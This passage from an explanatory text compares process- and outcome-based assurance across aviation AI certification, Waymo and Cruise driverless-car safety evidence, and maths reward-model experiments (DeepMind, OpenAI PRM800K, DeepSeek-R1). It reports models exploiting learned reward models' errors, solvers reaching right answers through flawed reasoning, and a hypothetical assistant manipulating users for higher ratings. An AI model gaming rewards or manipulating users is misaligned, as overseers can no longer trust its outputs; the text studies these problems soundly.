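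EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which is planned work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The work must also show that the component meets its requirements, copes with new inputs and tolerates small disturbances. The developers have to document where the training images came from and whether they cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. They must test the network on images it wasn't trained on and estimate how much worse it may perform on new ones. They also have to show that converting the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade it.

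SAE International, another engineering standards organisation, and EUROCAE are writing a similar joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first version is limited to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it covers nothing above Level C. EASA has also said it will initially refuse machine-learned components at Levels A and B.

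Levels A and B are also where testing is least able to make up for the missing traces. At Level C, the 3/t bound requires 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 simulators could complete in about four months. That might be feasible if the simulated flights were realistic enough. At Level B, the same simulators would need 34 years.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA mainly objects that the draft standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished network. EUROCAE's title for the draft in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) began with "Process Standard". The FAA wants developers to set requirements for properties of the deployed network and then show that it meets them. These properties include its expected error, how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and how it behaves outside its intended conditions.

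The FAA is right to put the finished network first, since a careful process can still produce a poor one. But if the developers collected all their test images in clear weather, a low error rate is little evidence of how the network will perform in fog. Someone has to examine how they gathered the data, which is much of what learning assurance covers. The FAA partly recognises this, because its list also includes whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

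Its first case was deliberately easy. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to pilots. The function is Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network's design, training data and intended operating conditions and supplied test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers could in principle check its answers against the algorithm's, but they would have no such reference for a network that finds runways.

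EASA applies the same reasoning to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without that verification, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk.

Neither regulator has finished its rules. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours approving individual low-risk projects first and writing general rules later. The joint standard has also been delayed. An SAE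 ballot that closed in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

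## Driverless cars: safety cases and crash records

Driverless cars once looked almost as hard to prove safe by testing as aircraft software. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The calculation uses the same arithmetic as the failure-free testing bound for aircraft. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. The most experienced developer had then logged about 1.3 million miles.

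Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has since driven almost that far. Its *Safety Impact* reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show how safe the cars were before they went on sale. They did not claim that the cars were dangerous, or that nobody could measure their safety in service. Their 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. One death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and two to nearly 580 million. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, so the same calculation for injuries requires only about 4 million injury-free miles.

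### Fewer injuries

Companies must report driverless crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo compares its reported crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its published rates imply roughly these counts:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
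|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human figures as exact, which they aren't.

The difference is largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, and human drivers would have had 93. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes, probably because a carefully driven car can still be hit from behind.

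The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance in the count of 64, the reduction ranges from about 60% to 76%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

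The IIHS study also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring, although both analyses depend on crash reports and mileage from Waymo. Results varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

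### Too few miles to judge deaths

At the national rate, human driving would lead to about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that distance with no deaths, and a 20% chance of having at most one. At least one person has died in a crash involving a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo did not cause that crash, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

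The national rate is also a rough guide, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a separate claim about deaths. The figure for serious injury or death is encouraging, but it is based on only three crashes and cannot show how much of the reduction applies to deaths.

Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about common kinds of fatal crash, but weaker evidence about new kinds that the software itself might cause. They also depend on how realistic the simulator is.

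### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Doing better than this benchmark on average makes the roads safer, but someone who would otherwise have ridden with a sober, attentive driver gains less. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, requiring driverless cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This would be hard to test with crash rates, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

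Insurance claims suggest that Waymo's safety record has little to do with its cars being newer than most. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern driver-assistance features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

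Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Location affects the comparison more. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and its human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below the local benchmark and 66% below Phoenix's. These choices change the size of the reduction, but none comes close to eliminating it.

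Driverless taxis also travel empty between passengers, with nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers crashes that involved at least a minor injury, an airbag deployment or a tow truck. Someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles and 28% of those involving driverless ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's cars therefore seem to crash less, although some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty.

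### Other roads and new software

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with little snow. It leaves out freeways, where the company has driven fewer miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV trying to get around a Waymo hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The results have held up in Atlanta, a recent addition, with 87% fewer injury crashes over 8.6 million miles, though this is little evidence about driving on ice.

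Software updates raise a similar problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) pointed out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, partly because dividing them would leave too few for each release.

Suppose a new release runs on every car for a month. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month that spring. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo would normally have about 11. A release that doubled Waymo's rate would have about 23, which the company would probably notice. A month without a serious-injury crash would be just enough to show that the release was better on that measure than human drivers, who would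 have between three and four such crashes in that distance. A month would provide almost no evidence about deaths, since even human drivers would average only about one every five months.

Miles driven on earlier releases are good evidence about a new one only if the releases are similar enough, so someone has to examine what changed and what the change could affect.

### What a safety case adds

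UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, sets out what a driverless car's safety case should contain. Developers must state their safety claims, explain why they believe them and provide the evidence. An independent assessor then reviews the case. Developers must also monitor the car in service and revise the case when the system changes or the evidence contradicts an assumption. The standard doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or a minimum number of test miles.

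A developer might claim that its car will not pass a school bus that has stopped to let children off. The evidence could include camera tests in poor light, simulated encounters and trials on a closed track. After release, each illegal pass would count against the claim, even if no child was nearby. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Nobody had been hurt, so the crash record would not have revealed the problem, but Waymo had also missed it in its checks before release.

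*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new combination of software and hardware is ready. Several would apply to the school-bus example, including compliance with traffic laws and behaviour around pedestrians. Others cover cybersecurity and how often cars get stuck in the road.

Some of Waymo's release criteria predict results. To estimate a release's crash rate, Waymo combines real crashes and near misses with simulations of how they could have turned out. It then compares the estimate with the crash rates of human drivers and earlier releases. Waymo also tests its software in dangerous situations created by other road users and compares it with a model of a sober, attentive driver. This partly makes up for the lack of crash rates for careful drivers. Other criteria concern the process,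 such as whether engineers have analysed all the hazards they planned to.

Waymo separates these approval procedures, which it calls its safety framework, from its safety case, which examines whether the procedures can be trusted. Waymo's predictions are then tested against crash data collected after release. If its predictions for many releases have been accurate, there is some reason to trust its prediction for the next one, even if the new software drives rather differently, because the miles driven by earlier releases are evidence about the approval method.

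Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the method is because Favarò and her colleagues, all at Waymo, left out the numerical targets. They wanted the industry and regulators to agree on measures first. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her and came to a stop. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which pulling over might have been sensible.

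Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for its public service. The department said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

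One crash is weak evidence about a crash rate, and another driver caused the first impact. But examining what the car did at each step showed that it could misclassify a collision and then make the injuries worse, a danger that a low crash rate would not have ruled out.

Cruise's lack of candour also gave the department reason to doubt the other evidence Cruise had provided. Regulators get most of their crash reports, mileage figures and safety cases from the companies, much as the courts depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu for information about Horizon. IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police but could not calculate a crash rate because it had no mileage figures for Cruise.

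### Approval rules in 2026

The US government does not approve driverless cars before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), companies must report a crash if the automated system was on in the 30 seconds before it and the crash met certain conditions, such as an airbag deploying. This system relies on outcomes, but companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, so a crash rate can't be calculated unless a company volunteers its mileage, as Waymo does.

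California requires evidence of safety before a driverless car can carry the public commercially. Under rules approved in April 2026, an ordinary car must first complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Automotive Fleet reports that the manufacturer must also prepare a safety case covering the hardware, software and operations. At Waymo's benchmark rate, an average human driver would have a 69% chance of driving those 100,000 miles without an injury crash. The test miles can therefore expose an obviously bad system, but the state has to rely on the safety case to judge whether any other system is good.

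The rules also require a company to modify its permit for seven kinds of later change, including a different level of automation and new days of operation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company must then meet further requirements for test miles, the safety case and other documents.

A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules combine inspecting the process with judging the result. Manufacturers will need audited safety management, credible tests and structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They will also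 have to monitor the vehicles in service and report on their performance. Regulators will need to collect mileage as well to calculate crash rates from those reports.

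## The first experiments on rewarding reasoning steps

Process-based and outcome-based inspection are much easier to compare on maths problems than on cars, because a computer can check thousands of answers in seconds. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI used maths problems for the first detailed comparisons of process supervision and outcome supervision in language models. Their models were far weaker than today's, and later work has revised some of their conclusions. But these experiments popularised the idea that developers could make AI safer by rewarding good reasoning, without making it less capable.

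Both teams used one model, the solver, to write out solutions and another, the reward model, to score them.

### How reward models learn

An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a whole solution reaches the right answer, and a process reward model (PRM) predicts whether each step is correct. The same language model can be trained as either, depending on the labels.

Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, burns 6 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 6. The right answer is 7 bags, but the solver makes a mistake in its second step:

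| What the solver wrote | Label for an ORM | Label for a PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 trays × 12 = 48 rolls | Wrong | Right |
| 48 − 6 burnt = 36 rolls | Wrong | Wrong |
| 36 ÷ 6 per bag = 6 bags | Wrong | Wrong, or no label |

The ORM's labels take little human effort to produce. The solver writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. Every step in a solution gets the same label, based on whether the final answer is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained ORMs this way at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A small model that wrote 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest ORM score did slightly better than a model about 30 times larger that made a single attempt. They recognised that some solutions would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still be labelled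 correct.

Labels for a process reward model (PRM) are expensive because a person has to read the solution and find the first mistake. DeepMind's team labeled every step after that mistake as wrong, while OpenAI's team left those steps unlabeled.

### Choosing among many solutions

Choosing between solutions with a PRM requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number, which OpenAI's team did by multiplying them. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. Scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 multiply to 0.94, while 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99 multiply to only 0.59 because of the one doubtful step.

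Multiplying the step scores also penalises long solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.98 multiply to 0.67, while three steps that score 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99 multiply to 0.69. Using the lowest step score instead would favour the longer solution, by 0.98 to 0.70. The choice made little difference in OpenAI's main test, where using the product solved 78.2% of problems and using the minimum solved 77.6%.

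In best-of-N selection, the solver writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The usual comparison is majority voting, which needs no reward model and takes the most common final answer. Suppose three of five solutions to the baker's problem give 6 bags and score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, while the other two give 7 bags and score 0.94 and 0.59. Majority voting picks 6, and best-of-5 picks 7. DeepMind's team combined the methods by adding the scores for each answer, which here gives 0.75 for 6 bags and 1.53 for 7.

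Generating more solutions makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but it also gives the reward model more chances to score a wrong one too highly. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose until the ORM had about 400 solutions to choose from and then began to fall. They suspected that larger searches were finding wrong solutions with very high scores.

### DeepMind's experiments on grade-school maths

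In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained solvers in two main ways on the grade-school word problems that Cobbe's team had collected. One solver saw five worked examples and then learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program kept those with the right answer, and the solver learned to imitate them. The researchers repeated this up to five times, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The other solver learned to imitate solutions written by people, which is a kind of process supervision because it teaches every step.

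To provide training data for the process reward model (PRM), people marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. The outcome reward model (ORM) was trained on 96 automatically labelled solutions to each training problem.

The researchers counted wrong final answers on 1,319 test problems. For each main method, they also took 200 problems that it had answered correctly and had people check the reasoning for mistakes. One solver had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, but wrote in its reasoning that there are "2 days in a day".

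The last column of the table combines the two measures to give the share of all problems with both a right answer and sound reasoning.

| What the solver learned from | How the researchers chose its solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 69% |
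| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 81% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 83% |

The two kinds of feedback gave similar accuracy on final answers. The solver that learned from final answers needed far less human work than the one that imitated people, and with majority voting it was only 1.2 percentage points less accurate. But its right answers were much more likely to come from flawed reasoning, which would matter to a teacher who wanted to show a child the working.

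Most of that difference came from how the solver learned, not from which reward model chose the solution. When both reward models chose among solutions from the solver that imitated people, 3.5% of the PRM's choices contained flawed reasoning, compared with 4.4% of the ORM's. That is about 7 versus 9 in 200 solutions.

Even the larger differences are uncertain, because the raters who checked the reasoning often disagreed. For the solver that learned from final answers, with majority voting, the rate of flawed reasoning was 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. For the solver that imitated people, the same two rates were 4.8% and 18.0%. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

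People agreed much better about where the first mistake was in the training solutions, many of which had wrong answers, with an agreement score of 0.915. Uesato and colleagues thought that a wrong answer usually comes from a fairly obvious mistake, while a flaw that still leads to the right answer can be subtle. Checking the steps therefore seems least reliable on solutions with right answers but flawed steps, where it could add most to checking the result.

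The reward models also helped identify answers that shouldn't be trusted. When the solver that imitated people skipped the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fifth of its original level. Under the same rule, the error rate of the solver that learned from final answers fell less, to about a third of its original level.

### Why the ORM partly learned to check steps

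Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's scores at each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels that the ORM had been trained to predict.

The baker's problem helps to explain this. After the first step, the ORM has only 4 × 12 = 48 to score. The outcome label for that step is "wrong" because of a later mistake, but many other solutions start the same way and end correctly. So the best prediction is a high score, which agrees with the step label.

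This can't be the whole explanation, because the ORM also agreed more with the step labels than with the outcome labels at the last step, when there was nothing left to predict. At that point the two sets of labels differ only for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a language model than working out the answer, and that the ORM therefore learned to predict the result by judging the reasoning.

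This made the ORM a better source of rewards than the answers it had learned from. In a further experiment, the researchers trained solvers to imitate the solutions or steps that a reward model scored highest:

| What the solver learned from | Reward model | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
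| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first solver had no human feedback on its steps, apart from the five worked examples. When it was rewarded directly for right answers, 12.4% of its right answers had flawed reasoning, even when an outcome reward model (ORM) chose the solutions. Rewarding high ORM scores instead reduced that to 5.5%. Once a solver had learned from human solutions, rewards from the process reward model (PRM) did no better than rewards from the ORM. The answer error rates are probably slightly too low, because the researchers used the test problems to choose which of the five training rounds to keep.

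Uesato and colleagues warned that this might not happen outside maths. In maths, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but an assistant that manipulates its users might get higher satisfaction ratings because of the manipulation. Those ratings would then give an ORM no training signal that manipulation is a bad step.

### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

In May 2023 OpenAI published a much larger experiment, in which process supervision clearly performed better. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a version of GPT-4 as the solver and a harder set of problems called MATH. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, and the neutral steps included those that were technically valid but misleading. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, about 80 times as many labels as DeepMind's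 team had.

To avoid paying people to find obvious mistakes, the researchers had the solver write many solutions to each problem, scored them with their best PRM so far, and mainly sent people the highest-scoring solutions with wrong answers. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, so the labels were likely to teach it something. The researchers then retrained the PRM and repeated the process, for a total of ten rounds. In a later simulation with smaller models, they estimated that a similar selection method made each label about 2.6 times as useful as random selection did.

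This way of choosing examples has a drawback for finding flawed reasoning behind right answers. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, so the PRM mostly learned from mistakes that checking the answer would have caught. The labellers also knew the correct final answer, which could have made them less strict with solutions that reached it, as the experiments on outcome bias suggest. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on this dataset for *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), it located the mistake in only 38% of solutions with flawed reasoning and right answers.

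### Choosing from 1,860 solutions

In the main test, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that the researchers had kept out of training. Lightman and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing one solution per problem:

| How the researchers chose the solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PRM | 78.2% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The PRM solved 29 more of the 500 problems than the ORM did, and its lead grew as there were more solutions to choose from. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM became slightly less accurate with more solutions, much as Cobbe's had, but the PRM did not.

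In Lightman and colleagues' experiments, the same GPT-4 model wrote all the solutions, and the reward models only chose between them. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning to improve the solver, so the inspection served as a gate rather than a reward, in the terms used for the engineer's beam calculations. They graded the chosen solutions by their final answers alone, so the 78.2% doesn't show how often the reasoning was sound.

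The comparison also wasn't entirely fair to either method. The researchers trained the ORM on 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, more than ten times as many as they used for the PRM, but the PRM had human labels on solutions picked to be informative. Training the ORM on the PRM's solutions would not have made the comparison fair, because so few of them had right answers.

### A fairer comparison with small models

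To separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the examples, the researchers needed both kinds of label on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM in place of people to label solutions for much smaller models. They trained three kinds of small reward model on identical solutions:

- a PRM that learned from the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake
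- an ORM that learned whether the large PRM had accepted every step
- an ORM that learned whether the final answer was right

The small PRM was best at choosing solutions with correct answers, whether the researchers had labelled one solution per problem or 200. The ORM trained using the large PRM came second, and the ORM trained on final answers came last.

This order suggests that step labels help in two ways. The first ORM did better than the second because the large PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The small PRM did better still because it was also trained on where each mistake was. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, step labels locate the mistake and show that the first six steps were fine, which a single "wrong" label can't do. On hard problems most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so another "wrong" label adds very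 little.

Lightman and colleagues thought the first ORM was the more relevant comparison, because they believed that wrong reasoning led to right answers unusually often on MATH. But somebody has to check the steps to produce that ORM's labels, even though each label is a single verdict on a whole solution. For a developer deciding whether to pay for step-checking, the ORM trained on final answers is the better comparison, and the PRM's lead over it was larger.

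They also used these results to explain why DeepMind had found so little difference in answer accuracy. In the small-model experiments, the PRM did about as well with a few step labels as the alternative did with many final-answer labels, and it did better once it had more step labels. This explanation is plausible because DeepMind's team had labelled steps in only 1,560 solutions. But the two teams also used different solvers and problems, and no experiment varied only the number of human labels.

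### Newer exams

MATH problems appear on many websites, so GPT-4's training data might have included some of them. The researchers therefore also tested the reward models on questions published after GPT-4's initial training, taken from US exams in calculus, chemistry and physics for advanced school pupils and from the AMC maths competitions. The solver generated 100 solutions to each question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
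|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM did best on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although its labels came only from maths problems. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of its results on the AMC. Each exam has few questions, but the PRM's consistent lead is good evidence that it had not just learned the peculiarities of MATH. The lead is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because these questions also have short, definite answers that depend on calculation.

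### The claim that safety cost nothing

In AI research, an alignment tax is the performance a model loses when its developers make it safer. If the tax is high, companies competing to offer the most capable model have a reason to avoid the safer method. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), a post announcing the results, OpenAI argued that process supervision was safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, while outcome supervision can reward bad reasoning that happens to succeed. It also said that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in maths, because it improved performance.

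The experiments supported the claim about performance for choosing between solutions to maths problems, but they didn't measure the cost of labelling. A program can check final answers almost for free, while PRM800K required hundreds of thousands of human judgments. In a field such as law or medicine, the labellers would have to be experts.

OpenAI's experiments did not test the claim about safety. The post said that process supervision "directly trains the model" to reason in ways people endorse, but only reward models learned from the step labels. OpenAI never rewarded the solver for good reasoning or measured whether its reasoning improved. DeepMind's experiments come closer to testing the claim, since solvers that imitated human solutions made fewer reasoning errors. But the experiments were small, the raters often disagreed, and rewards from an ORM removed much of the difference in errors.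 Both teams also judged only the written steps, which may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

It was also unclear whether a PRM would remain accurate if a developer used it to train a solver. Lightman and colleagues published some wrong solutions that their PRM had scored highly. One included the claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms, when it repeats every 10, and the researchers noted that the PRM occasionally missed counting mistakes like this. Rewarding such mistakes in training could make them more common, as with the step inspector in the beam example. DeepMind's solvers showed no obvious sign of this, but they went through at most five rounds of training.

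OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew whether the results would hold outside maths. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared similar reward models across 14 subjects and found that the PRM no longer had the advantage over the ORM that it had shown in maths.

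## Reasoning models trained on final answers

Despite OpenAI's results with step labels, one of the best-documented reasoning models learned maths from final answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason without human-written solutions.

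The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text and gave it problems in maths, programming and logic. A program compared each maths answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model received rewards only for correct results and for putting its reasoning and answer between the correct markers. They did not first train the model to imitate human solutions, partly because people often leave out the points where they stopped to check their work.

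### How the training works

R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question. The training program then calculated each attempt's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the baker's problem reach the right answer, 7 bags, and receive a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the model to make the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

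Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt correctly calculates 4 × 12 = 48 and then makes a mistake that leads to a wrong answer, training discourages both steps. Training also encourages a mistake that happens to lead to the right answer. The method works because good steps appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, but this difference only shows over many attempts, and R1-Zero made about five million.

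On the 2024 AIME, a difficult US maths competition for school pupils, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning traces also grew longer, and it increasingly rechecked its work and tried other approaches, although the training did not directly reward those habits. The same training produced no meaningful improvement on AIME in much smaller models.

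R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added training examples of more readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. This reward depended on the trace but not on whether the reasoning was sound, and it slightly reduced performance.

### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

DeepSeek had also tried process reward models (PRMs). Guo and colleagues gave three reasons for abandoning them:

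- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to produce in large numbers.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes, and retraining the PRM to fix them takes more computing power and complicates the process.

A step is harder to define in R1's traces than in the short solutions from the earlier experiments. In a long trace, R1 may follow an idea for a page and then abandon it, and it isn't obvious whether to count that page as wrong steps or as a sensible attempt.

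A model in training can exploit any learned scorer, and DeepSeek avoided outcome reward models (ORMs) as well as process reward models (PRMs) for reasoning tasks. Its choice was therefore partly about whether to use a learned scorer or a fixed program, and not only about whether to score steps or answers. A program that could reliably check steps would be much harder to exploit than a PRM.

A later experiment supports DeepSeek's concern. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a model to maximise a PRM's combined step scores. The scores rose, but the model's accuracy did not.

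Guo and colleagues accepted that process reward models (PRMs) were good at choosing among finished solutions and guiding a search for one. They found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training, but gave no figures for that comparison. They did not claim that PRMs could never work.

R1 showed that a developer could greatly improve a model's performance without rewarding individual reasoning steps. It did not establish whether the reasoning was sound, because AIME scores count only final answers.

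### Automatic step labels

Researchers had already found a way to label steps without paying people. A model continues a solution several times from each step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, did this for about 500,000 maths problems. They collected six to eight solutions to each problem and generated eight continuations from every step, so labelling a ten-step solution took up to 80 continuations. In their main version, a step counted as right if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

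These labels can be wrong in both directions. In the baker's problem, the solver wrote 48 − 6 = 36. If one of the eight continuations notices the mistake and changes 36 to 42, it will reach the correct answer of 7 bags, and the wrong step will be marked as correct. On a hard problem, a sound step may be marked as incorrect because the model never finishes the solution from there.

Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the count estimates the chance of future success, not whether the current step is correct. It also depends on which model writes the continuations. Nobody inspects the step itself, so although these labels resemble process supervision, all their information comes from final answers.

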